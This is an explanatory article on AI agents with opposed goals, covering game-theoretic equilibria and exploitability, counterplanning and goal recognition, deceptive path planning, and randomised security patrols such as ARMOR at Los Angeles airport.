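# AI agents with opposed goals in cybersecurity and strategic games

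## Opposed goals and the basic concepts of game theory

Two agents have opposed goals when an outcome that suits one tends to hurt the other. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, whether a person or a program. Two poker players have opposed goals, and so do a network intruder and the software that protects the network. These problems differ from ordinary optimisation because the opponent also makes choices. An engineer designing a bridge can take the wind as given, but an attacker will study the defence and adapt to it.

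Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. John von Neumann published its founding theorem in 1928, and computer scientists were applying related ideas to programs by the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers player that improved by playing against itself. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces progress from Samuel's program through Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo in Go to superhuman poker programs. Security researchers have used game theory to plan patrols, and AI agents now attack and defend computer networks. All of these fields use the same few definitions.

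### Full and partial opposition

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so the two sides have nothing to bargain over. A thief and the owner of a safe play a zero-sum game if every dollar the thief takes is a dollar the owner loses and neither cares about anything else.

In a *general-sum game*, gains and losses need not cancel, so the players' goals may conflict only in part. Most real security problems are general-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies the models behind patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport and on American passenger flights, and notes that the deployed versions are not zero-sum. For example, a terrorist group has to pay for an attack, and it may value a target as propaganda, which may matter little to the defender.

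One of their examples has two targets. If the attacker hits the first, the defender gets 1 and the attacker 0 when it is guarded, and the defender gets 0 and the attacker 1 when it is not. If the attacker hits the second, the defender gets 3 and the attacker 2 when it is guarded, and the defender gets 2 and the attacker 3 when it is not. The two sides disagree about where the guard should stand, since guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. But wherever the guard is, both sides do better if the attacker switches from the first target to the second. A defender in such a game can therefore gain by steering the attacker to a different target, as well as by stopping the attack. Steering can't help in a zero-sum game, because any outcome the attacker prefers is worse for the defender.

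### A game with two targets

A small zero-sum game can illustrate most of the theory. A defender has one guard to place at one of two targets, which are worth 4 and 1 to an attacker. The attacker picks one target and gains its full value if it is unguarded, or nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

| Attacker's gain | Guard at first target | Guard at second target |
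|---|---|---|
| Attack first target | 0 | 4 |
| Attack second target | 1 | 0 |

A *strategy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it may face. Machine-learning researchers call it a *policy*. In this game the rule can be as short as "guard the first target", but in poker it has to cover every hand and every sequence of bets.

Neither side does well here by always making the same choice. If the defender always guards the first target, an attacker who finds this out hits the second and gains 1 each time. Always guarding the second lets the attacker hit the first, and the defender loses 4. Likewise, a defender who can predict the attack will guard that target. Both sides therefore do better with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

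Let *p* be the probability that the guard stands at the first target. An attack on the first target then earns 4(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second earns *p*. The attacker will take whichever is larger, so the defender should make the larger of the two as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, and the defender does best where they meet:

4(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.8.

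With the guard at the first target 80% of the time, the attacker earns 0.8 on average from either target.

The attacker can run the same calculation. Let *q* be the probability of attacking the first target. If the guard is at the first target, the attacker succeeds only at the second and earns 1 − *q*. If the guard is at the second, the attacker earns 4*q*. These are equal when *q* = 0.2, which earns the attacker 0.8 wherever the guard stands. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this technique equalising payoffs. They open with a very similar game, in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other guesses a hand.

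The attacker goes for the valuable target only a fifth of the time because of how the defender would respond. If the attacker hit that target any more often, the defender would do best to always guard it, and every attack on it would fail.

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent strategy. Every attack earns 0.8 against the 80/20 guard, so the attacker's 20/80 mix is a best response, as is any other attack. Every placement of the guard loses 0.8 against the 20/80 attack, so the 80/20 guard is also a best response. The pair is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may mix. The proof maps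 each combination of strategies to the combinations made up of best responses to it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination is among its own best responses.

### The minimax theorem and hidden information

Von Neumann's theorem came first and is stronger, though it covers only two-player zero-sum games. He proved that every finite game of this kind has a number *V*, the *value* of the game, with two properties. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least *V* on average, whatever the opponent does. The other has a mixed strategy that loses at most *V* on average, whatever the opponent does. As a formula:

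$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y$$

Here *A* is the table of gains, *x* lists the attacker's probabilities, *y* lists the defender's, and the product *x*ᵀ*Ay* is the attacker's average gain. On the left, the attacker picks a mix first and the defender responds knowing that mix. On the right, the defender goes first. Without mixing, going first is a handicap. In the guard game, an attacker who must announce a target gains 0, while a defender who must announce a position loses 1. With mixing, the attacker's average gain is 0.8 whichever side goes first.

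A player in a zero-sum game can publish the probabilities of its optimal strategy without losing anything. For the same reason, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, a defender in such a game who commits first to a random patrol while the attacker watches reaches the same solution as one who moves at the same time as the attacker. This need not hold in general-sum games.

The defender has to keep the outcome of the draw secret. If the attacker could see where the guard stands today, the defender's best option would be to put the guard at the first target and lose 1 per attack, which is 0.2 more than the defender loses with secrecy.

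A game has *imperfect information* when a player cannot see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards or pieces. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, which defines an *information state* as the set of all histories of play that look identical to the player to act. Each set has a single member in chess, but in poker it has one for every hand the opponent might hold. A strategy must prescribe the same behaviour for every history in a set, because the player cannot tell them apart.

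When players have hidden information, their actions can also reveal it. A poker player who bets high only with strong cards reveals the strength of their hand with every bet. Schmid and colleagues describe the remedy as playing so that one's actions do not give away one's private information. Computing an equilibrium produces this behaviour, so nobody has to program bluffing separately. The need to conceal information is also why the search methods used to master chess and Go do not carry over directly to poker.

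### Exploitability

Suppose the defender does not work out the equilibrium and tosses a fair coin instead. An attack on the first target now earns 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and an attack on the second earns 0.5. The attacker's best response is to hit the first target every time for 2.0, which is 1.2 more than the value of the game. That difference is the strategy's *exploitability*: how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond what that opponent would get against an equilibrium strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, write it in essentially this form:

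$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - V$$

where *u*(*τ*, *σ*) is the average gain of an opponent who plays *τ* against *σ*, and *V* is that opponent's gain at equilibrium. Four ways of placing the guard compare as follows.

| Share of time at first target | Attacker's best response | Attacker earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Attack the second | 1.0 | 0.2 |
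| 80% | Either | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | Attack the first | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0% | Attack the first | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The guard in the top row is completely predictable but much safer than the coin toss, because randomness protects a defender only if the probabilities are about right.

Researchers use "exploitability" for slightly different quantities. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) measures what the opponent could gain by switching from its present strategy to a best response. By this definition, the coin-tossing defender's exploitability is 1.5 rather than 1.2 if the attacker currently always hits the second target and earns 0.5. Schmid and colleagues give each pair of strategies a single score, the average of the two sides' figures, which is 1.0 for this pair. All these measures are zero at an equilibrium,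 but published values away from equilibrium are not interchangeable.

Exploitability also describes only the worst case. A highly exploitable strategy may still beat every opponent it meets if none of them finds the weakness. The best response is easy to work out in a game with four outcomes, but finding it in a large game may be as hard as learning to play the game.

### Cycles and self-play

Agents can be ranked by who beats whom, without considering the worst case, when the game is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which each agent *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and the result of *v* against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Elo ratings in chess rest on a closely related assumption.

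Ratings can't describe which actions win in rock-paper-scissors, because scissors would have to rate above paper, paper above rock, and rock above scissors. No action is best against every opponent. In equilibrium, a player chooses each action with probability one third and breaks even on average against any strategy.

Real games are seldom purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between such agents splits into a transitive part, where skill counts, and a cyclic part, where every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, looked for cycles in records of real Xiangqi play and designed its training around them. Both Xiangqi players can see the whole position, so cycles among real, imperfect players also occur in games without hidden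 information.

Cycles matter for AI because of *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In the simplest version, the agent trains until it beats its latest copy, then a copy of the improved agent becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. The opponent is always at about the right level, and nobody has to supply games played by experts. But the method relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

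In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts out always playing rock learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. The fourth version is identical to the first, even though the training record looks like unbroken progress because each version beats the one before it every round.

The guard game cycles in the same way if each side keeps training against the other's latest strategy. The guard moves to the first target, the attacker switches to the second, the guard follows, and the attacker goes back to the first. Averaging the guard's strategy over the whole history does not make it optimal, because the guard has spent half its time at each target, which is equivalent to the coin toss and has the same exploitability of 1.2. (In rock-paper-scissors, the average happens to be the equilibrium.) If each side instead responds to the average of everything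 its opponent has done so far, the averages converge to optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum games. Strong poker programs use more refined algorithms related to this method. Another remedy is to train against a population of varied opponents.

How much of this trouble to expect depends on the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods by which agents learn from reward, reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information. With hidden information or general-sum payoffs, self-play can oscillate, and the resulting policy may be easy to exploit. Even the convergence proof applies only as training continues without limit, while any actual program is trained for a finite time.

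### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are the only ones that guarantee a player at least the game's value on average against any opponent, even one that knows the full strategy. Nash observed that if the game has several equilibria, each player's payoff is the same in all of them, and a player can use its strategy from any one of them regardless of which the opponent chooses.

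This guarantee only limits the defender's losses, and a defender who relies on it can miss large gains from an attacker's mistakes. If an attacker always hits the first target, the equilibrium guard still loses 0.8 per attack, the same as against the best possible attacker. A defender who noticed the habit could always guard the first target and lose nothing, but the attacker may notice as well, switch to the second target and gain 1.

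An equilibrium strategy does gain from some of an opponent's mistakes. If the guard game has a third target worth 0.5, the equilibrium guard never protects it and doesn't need to, because an attacker who hits it earns 0.5 instead of the 0.8 available elsewhere. But the equilibrium strategy does not exploit mistakes that hurt the opponent only if the player deviates from equilibrium to punish them.

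How far an agent should deviate from equilibrium then depends on how much risk it accepts. Li and Huang built an agent that sets an explicit limit on its exploitability. It tracks how often the opponent takes each action and models only the departures from equilibrium that the evidence supports. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays freely. Before using the resulting strategy, the agent computes its exploitability and discards the strategy if it exceeds the limit. Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one opponent whose play was slightly off at many points, a half-weight on an accurate model captured 46% of the winnings available to a full best response, with 6% of its exploitability. An agent can therefore gain a good part of the winnings while adding little exploitability,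 at least in games small enough for an exact check.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, this guarantee no longer holds. Another example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how it fails when the players' interests partly overlap. The defender can guard one of two targets. Stopping an attack is worth 1 to the defender at the first target and 2 at the second, and a successful attack is worth 0 at either. The attacker gets 1 at the first target if it is guarded and 2 if it is not, and 0 or 1 at the second. The defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always guard the first target, which gives the attacker 1 from attacking either target. The attacker therefore loses nothing by choosing the second, but the defender then gets 0 instead of 1. If the defender guarded the first target only two-thirds of the time, and the second otherwise, it would average 2/3 wherever the attack came. The equilibrium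 strategy is therefore not the one with the highest guaranteed average payoff, as it would be in a two-player zero-sum game.

General-sum games can also have several equilibria, and one player's strategy from one may not form an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another. Driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is driving on the right, but two oncoming drivers who follow different ones will collide. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this problem does not arise in their basic model of security games, where the attacker hits a single target. In that model, any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker.

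With three players, the guarantee fails even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose each player names left or right, and a player who ends up alone pays 1 to each of the other two. If all three choose independently and with equal probability, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to toss a coin each round and both name the side it picks, the third is alone half the time and loses 1 per round on average, whatever it does. The equilibrium protects a player when one of the others changes strategy, but not when both change together. Schmid and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to equilibrium play, but they confine it to two-player zero-sum games for this kind of reason, and write that it is unclear how effective equilibrium strategies would be with more players.

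## Inferring an opponent's goal and blocking it

The defender in the guard game knew what each target was worth to the attacker. Real defenders often have to work out an opponent's goal from its actions. *Counterplanning* is the branch of AI planning that deals with this problem. A counterplanning agent infers its opponent's goal and then acts to block it.

### Carbonell's model

Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the idea in *The Counterplanning Process* (1979) and in a journal article, *Counterplanning* (1981). His program POLITICS read short accounts of international disputes and answered questions about what each side might do next. It stored ranked goals for each country as seen from a particular political outlook. With the outlook of a conservative American policy maker, it advised Congress to vote against the Panama Canal treaty because Russia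 would try to take control of the canal. With a liberal outlook, it recommended negotiating with Russia to stop the arms race.

Carbonell illustrates the reasoning with a prison guard and a prisoner. The guard does *obstructive* counterplanning, which aims to stop someone else from reaching a goal. The guard first tries to discover the escape plan. If that fails, the guard imagines being the prisoner and, if stealing the keys looks sensible, keeps them out of reach. If no plan comes to mind, the guard can take general precautions, such as pointing a gun at the prisoner. The prisoner does *constructive* counterplanning, which pursues a goal despite someone else's efforts to block it. The prisoner might offer a bribe, or claim to be about to blow up the prison so that the guard runs for safety. Either of them may give up if the goal isn't worth what they would lose by continuing.

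The right move depends on the kind of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, one side can fully succeed only if the other fails. In a *plan conflict*, the plans interfere with each other, but the goals may be compatible. For example, a husband who wants to go bowling and a wife who wants to go shopping both need the car, but one can drop the other off. Carbonell rated plan conflicts on six scales, such as whether the interference was deliberate and whether it blocked the goal or was just inconvenient. These ratings helped to select a strategy. A polite request, for instance, may settle an accidental conflict but is unlikely to settle a deliberate one.

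About forty strategies covered most of the conflicts Carbonell considered. Some thwart the opponent directly, by taking control of a resource or removing something the opponent's plan requires. Others divert the opponent by threatening something it values more, or by pretending to. In one of his stories, a man at a party gets rid of a rival by phoning in a false report that the rival's house is on fire. An agent can also protect its own goal by finding another route to it, compromising, or offering the opponent something else it wants. If the goal is important enough, the agent may fight the interference and change its own plan at the same time. In Carbonell's example, the builders of the Seabrook nuclear power plant changed their construction plans to placate environmentalists while taking legal action against the protesters.

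Carbonell wrote the strategies by hand and assumed that each side already knows the other's main goals. For example, a prison guard knows that a prisoner wants to escape and only has to guess how. Later researchers replaced the hand-written strategies with general planning programs, which can also estimate the opponent's goal.

### Goal recognition as planning

A planning program, or *planner*, takes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used ordinary planners to work backwards from actions to goals. Their observer has a list of goals that the agent might be pursuing. For each goal *G*, it runs the planner twice. The first run looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O*, and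 the second looks for the cheapest plan that does not. The difference is the extra cost of complying with the observations:

$$\Delta(G) = \text{cost}(G, O) - \text{cost}(G, \text{not } O)$$

A goal is likely if the observed actions are cheap on the way to it. Ramírez and Geffner therefore define the odds of the observations under a goal as

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,\Delta(G)}$$

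where *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The two probabilities add up to 1, so *P*(*O* | *G*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(*β*Δ)). Bayes' rule then multiplies this figure by the goal's prior probability, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all the goals.

Suppose an agent moves around a grid at a cost of 1 per square, and its first move is upward. One possible goal is directly above the starting square. Without that first move, the agent would have to step aside and back again, which takes 2 extra moves, so Δ = −2. The other possible goal is above and to the right. The agent could reach it in the same number of moves by going right first, so Δ = 0. With *β* = 1, the probability of the upward move is 1/(1 + *e*⁻²) = 0.88 under the first goal and 0.50 under the second. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability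 of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or about 64%.

The observer can't be much surer than this after one upward move. Even a very large *β* raises the probability of the first goal only to two-thirds, because in this model an agent heading for the second goal would still start upward half the time. If the agent had moved right instead, the probability of the second goal would have risen to 81%, since moving right is a detour on the way to the first goal.

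The formula uses only the optimal plan of each kind. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the observations, the model gives the observations a probability of one half, though counting the plans would suggest one quarter. It also assumes that actions have predictable results and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems. In one set, a simulated hacker attacked a group of servers to achieve one of about 15 goals. When the observer saw only 10% of the hacker's actions, an average of 1.8 goals tied as most likely, and the true goal was always among them. At 30%, the average fell to 1.1. It was harder to guess which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. After 10% of the actions, six words were still tied, and an exact planner needed about 20 minutes per problem. The hacker followed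 an optimal plan and did not try to hide its purpose, so its goal was easier to recognise than a careful intruder's would be.

### Reaching a landmark first

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, added a way to block the goal. They study a *seeker*, which pursues a goal, and a *preventer*, which tries to stop it. The preventer doesn't have to predict the seeker's exact plan. It looks for a *landmark*, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for the goal. If every road to an airport crosses the same bridge, being on the bridge is a landmark, and closing the bridge defeats every route. The algorithm works as follows:

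1. Run goal recognition on the actions seen so far and keep the most likely goals.
2. Find the landmarks that these goals share, and keep those that the preventer has some action to block.
3. Work out how soon each side could reach each landmark, and choose the earliest one on the seeker's way that the preventer can reach in time.
4. Plan a sequence of actions that blocks it.

In one example, cameras spot a fleeing terrorist at a junction on the way to the airport. The terrorist must pass through two more junctions to get there, and the police can set up only one checkpoint. They put it at the next junction, the first place where they can still stop the terrorist.

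The preventer can succeed even if it guesses the wrong goal, as long as the true goal shares the landmark. Waiting helps it identify the goal but leaves less time to block it. In delivery problems, where the preventer could disable a truck or plane, it identified the true goal 60% of the time after the seeker had carried out 10% of its plan, and 90% of the time after 70%. Its success at blocking the delivery rose from 70% to 80% when half the plan was complete, then fell to 60%. Each figure comes from only ten problems, but success declined more sharply in other domains. On a grid with locked doors, the preventer never succeeded once the seeker had completed 70% of its plan.

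### Moving before the goal is clear

The 2018 algorithm takes no action until the likely goals share a landmark that the preventer can reach in time. Early on, the seeker could be heading almost anywhere, and the likely goals may share no such landmark. By the time they do, the seeker may be too close to stop. In some tasks, the preventer never both knows enough and is near enough, so waiting for certainty always fails. The preventer could instead guess which goal to block, as a mixed strategy would do at random. Pozanco and colleagues wanted a plan that would work whichever of the likely goals was the real one.

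In *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022), the preventer moves while it waits. It lists the landmarks it could block for each possible goal and gives more weight to those shared by several goals. It then computes a *centroid*, a reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost of getting to these landmarks, and takes one step towards it. After the seeker's next action, it updates the list of likely goals and repeats these steps until it finds a shared landmark that it can block.

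In their example, a terrorist may leave a city by bus, train or plane. Three squares in the middle of the map are landmarks for both the bus and the train, so each has a weight of 2/9, while each of the three exits has a weight of 1/9. The patrol car moves one square towards the middle. The terrorist then goes north, which makes the airport unlikely, and the patrol's next move blocks the way to both other exits. If the patrol had stood still for the first turn, it could not have stopped the terrorist. But the early move would have been a mistake if the terrorist had headed for the airport, which the patrol could have blocked from where it started.

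The researchers ran 100 random tasks in each of four domains. In the police domain, a patrol chases a terrorist on a 10-by-10 map. In the blocks domain, a robot arm spells a word while an opponent paints blocks to make them unusable. In the Mars domain, a martian disrupts a rover's experiments. In the recruitment domain, two companies compete for graduates. The table gives the share of tasks in which the preventer stopped the seeker, rounded to the nearest 10%.

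| Domain | Wait | Move at random | Head for one random candidate | Move to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Blocks | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Mars | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Recruitment | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Moving to the centroid worked better than waiting in all four domains. In most of them, about half of the gain came from heading for any candidate, and in the Mars domain the centroid added no further gain. The martian can travel anywhere in a single action, which probably explains why its position mattered so little. The method is also slow, taking about 40 seconds per round on the police map.

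All these success rates apply to seekers that don't react to the preventer. In every test, the seeker chose an optimal plan in advance and stuck to it, even after the preventer had started to move.

### Opponents who hide their goals

A seeker who expects to be watched has reason to avoid the shortest path. In the police example, a terrorist bound for the airport could take one step north first, and the algorithm would commit the patrol to blocking the other two exits. Pozanco and colleagues left deceptive seekers to future work.

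*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) had already shown how an agent can use goal recognition to deceive an observer. In the paper's example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations, and an observer will send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear. The convoy can hide its goal by keeping another destination at least as likely, or it can make a false destination look more likely than the true one. It can plan both kinds of deception in advance with the formula the observer uses to infer its goal. Masters and Sardina use a simplified version that scores each goal by the path cost from the agent's current position minus the path cost from the start. The goal with the lowest score is the most likely.

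Even the best deception of this kind must fail before the end, because close to the true goal every path gives it away. With one decoy, and distances that are the same in both directions, setting the two goals' scores equal gives the radius within which this happens:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,d(\text{goal}, \text{decoy}) + d(\text{start}, \text{goal}) - d(\text{start}, \text{decoy})\,\big]$$

Suppose the start is 10 miles from each of two destinations, which are 12 miles apart. The radius is then 6 miles. If a convoy first drives 8 miles to the point midway between the destinations, both remain equally likely until it gets there. Its destination becomes clear as it drives the last 6 miles, for a total of 14 miles instead of 10. A blocker that waits until the destination is clear can still win if it can reach the destination, or a landmark on the way, during those last 6 miles.

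Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, extended deception beyond movement on a map, using landmarks and centroids, which the preventer also uses. But much of this research assumes an observer that is too easy to fool. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) points out that the deceiver commonly knows how the observer draws its conclusions, while the observer often doesn't suspect deception. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) adds that observers in earlier methods could only watch, and studies one that can interfere. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, study an agent that must repeatedly deceive an observer that learns.

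### Planning against an opponent who expects to be watched

Recognising a goal and blocking it are parts of a larger task that Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, call adversarial reasoning. They divide it into recognising the opponent's intent, discovering deception and forming a strategy that accounts for the opponent's countermoves. They argue that game theory can't do all of this alone, because real opponents have training, habits and biases, and that a practical system would also need methods from planning, cognitive modelling and machine learning.

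Their main example is CADET, a program that turned an officer's outline of a battle into a plan of up to 500 actions. For each action, it used stored rules to add a likely enemy reaction and then a response to that reaction. Nine military officers graded plans from CADET and from human staff without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10, and the human staff's averaged 4.4. CADET did not look ahead, although its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, and it could not reason about deception. The officers judged the plans on paper, so the test did not measure how the plans would fare against an enemy trying to defeat them.

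Game theory handles deception by allowing for the possibility that an opponent's movements are meant to mislead. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, model an attacker who secretly has one of two goals and a defender who must divide its resources between them. The defender commits resources as the attacker moves and can't take them back. In this zero-sum game, the attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal, and the defender wants as many as possible. Rostobaya and colleagues solve for a form of Nash equilibrium in which the defender updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, knowing that the attacker may be bluffing.

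In equilibrium, the defender tracks how close the attacker has come to the goal that was more likely at the outset. After each move, it backs that goal with a probability equal to the new progress towards it divided by the length of the move, and otherwise backs the other goal. If the two goals were equally likely at the outset, the defender can track either one.

The convoy's map shows the effect. The convoy is now the attacker, and the defender places one unit of resources for each mile it drives. Suppose the convoy's true goal is the one whose distance the defender tracks. The 8-mile drive to the midpoint brings the convoy 4 miles closer to this goal, so the defender chooses it with probability one half and places 4 units there on average. The defender also places all 6 units from the last stretch there. The total is 10, the same as on the direct road, so the detour gains the convoy nothing.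 A defender who always chose the likelier goal, and broke ties in favour of the decoy, would have placed only 6 units at the true goal.

The attacker randomises too. If its goal is the less likely one, it takes the path that does best against the defender's rule. If its goal is the more likely one, it sometimes follows that same path before branching off, so that the shared part doesn't reveal its goal.

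This protection requires much more information than goal recognition. The defender needs a prior probability for each goal and a payoff for every outcome, and the solution covers only two goals in a zero-sum game. Pozanco and colleagues' preventer can work in any domain that a planner can represent, and it handled up to six possible goals in the 2022 tests. However, it relies on the seeker not trying to mislead it.

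## Randomised patrols at airports and ports

In counterplanning, the defender watches the attacker to work out its goal, but with patrols the attacker usually watches the defender. A group that plans to attack an airport can spend weeks noting where the police set up checkpoints, then choose a road and a time when it is usually unguarded.

Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) was vulnerable to this in the mid-2000s. Its police could staff checkpoints on only a few of the roads into the airport, and according to Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), they often moved them predictably from week to week. One of their assistant chiefs, Erroll Southers, was also associate director of a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California. There he came across the work of Milind Tambe, a computer scientist using game theory to make patrols unpredictable.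 Tambe's group adapted its software for the airport and named it ARMOR. The police began using it to place checkpoints in August 2007 and to schedule bomb-sniffing dogs that November.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed undercover officers on passenger flights, adopted a related system, IRIS, in October 2009. The US Coast Guard has used another, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. All three systems treat patrolling as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (here the defender) commits to a strategy and a follower (the attacker) observes it and responds.

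### The value of committing first

A small game from Pita, Jain and colleagues' *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008) shows how a leader can gain from commitment. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which earns 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to D, the follower does better with R, and the leader gets 3.

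The leader can earn more with a mixed strategy, playing U with probability *p*. The follower earns *p* from L and 2(1 − *p*) from R, so it prefers R as long as *p* is below 2/3. Against R, the leader earns 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. The leader should therefore raise *p* to 2/3, the point beyond which the follower would switch to L, and earn 11/3, or about 3.67.

At that point the follower is indifferent, and the leader would get only 5/3 if the follower chose L. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it. In the strong version, which the patrol systems use, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The tie-breaking rule matters little here, because a leader who plays U 66% of the time makes R strictly better for the follower and still earns 3.66.

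With ties broken this way, the leader always does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its Nash strategy. In a zero-sum game, such as the guard game, it does no better, so commitment can help only when the two sides' interests partly overlap.

The follower also has to believe the commitment, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play U every time. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for believing a patrol's commitment. The defender has to act every day, while the attacker can watch for a long time before acting, so a patient attacker would notice if the police drifted from their chosen probabilities.

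Some attackers may not watch the patrols before they strike, because surveillance takes time and effort and undercover officers are hard to spot. The defender may then not know whether to use a Stackelberg or a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the choice doesn't matter in many security games. If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The LAX checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single road. Air marshal patrols may not, since a marshal who flies out also has to fly back, but Stackelberg strategies that weren't also Nash strategies were extremely rare in the researchers' experiments. These exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

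### Security games

A *security game* has a list of targets and a limited number of patrols. Each target *t* has four payoffs: one for each side if the attacker hits it while it is covered, and one for each side if it is uncovered. Cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If *c*ₜ is the probability that a patrol covers the target, the attacker's average payoff from attacking it is

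$$U_a(t) = c_t\,U_a^{c}(t) + (1 - c_t)\,U_a^{u}(t)$$

where the superscripts stand for covered and uncovered. The defender's average payoff, *U*_d(*t*), has the same form.

These payoffs depend only on the attacked target and whether it is covered. A bomb in terminal 1 does the same damage whether the police were in terminal 2 or terminal 3. The software can therefore work with one probability per target instead of one for every combination of posts. With three dog teams and eight terminals, that means 8 numbers instead of 56. For *m* patrols that can each cover any one target, the defender's problem is to choose the coverage, and the target *t** that it wants the attacker to prefer, so as to

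$$\text{maximise } U_d(t^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_a(t^*) \ge U_a(t) \text{ for every } t, \quad \sum_t c_t \le m, \quad 0 \le c_t \le 1$$

The first condition makes *t** a best response for the attacker. Once *t** is fixed, the problem is linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The defender can solve it once for each target and keep the best answer.

The following payoffs come from Shieh, An and colleagues' *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*.

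| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose one patrol covers target 1 with probability *c* and target 2 otherwise. The attacker's expected payoff is 4 − 8*c* at target 1 and 3*c* − 1 at target 2. These are equal at *c* = 5/11, or about 45%. Below that, the attacker prefers target 1, and the defender gets at most 0.64. Above it, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets 10 − 17*c*, which is highest when *c* is as low as possible. The defender therefore does best by committing to *c* = 5/11, where the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets 2.27. This covers target 1 just enough to make target 2 at least as attractive to the attacker, and leaves the rest of the patrol's time for target 2.

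### Several kinds of attacker

The LAX police didn't know who might attack. A well-funded terrorist group could do far more damage than an amateur, and might value the targets differently. ARMOR handles this with a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, which gives each type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability that the police are facing that type. The police choose a single mixed strategy, and each type plays its best response.

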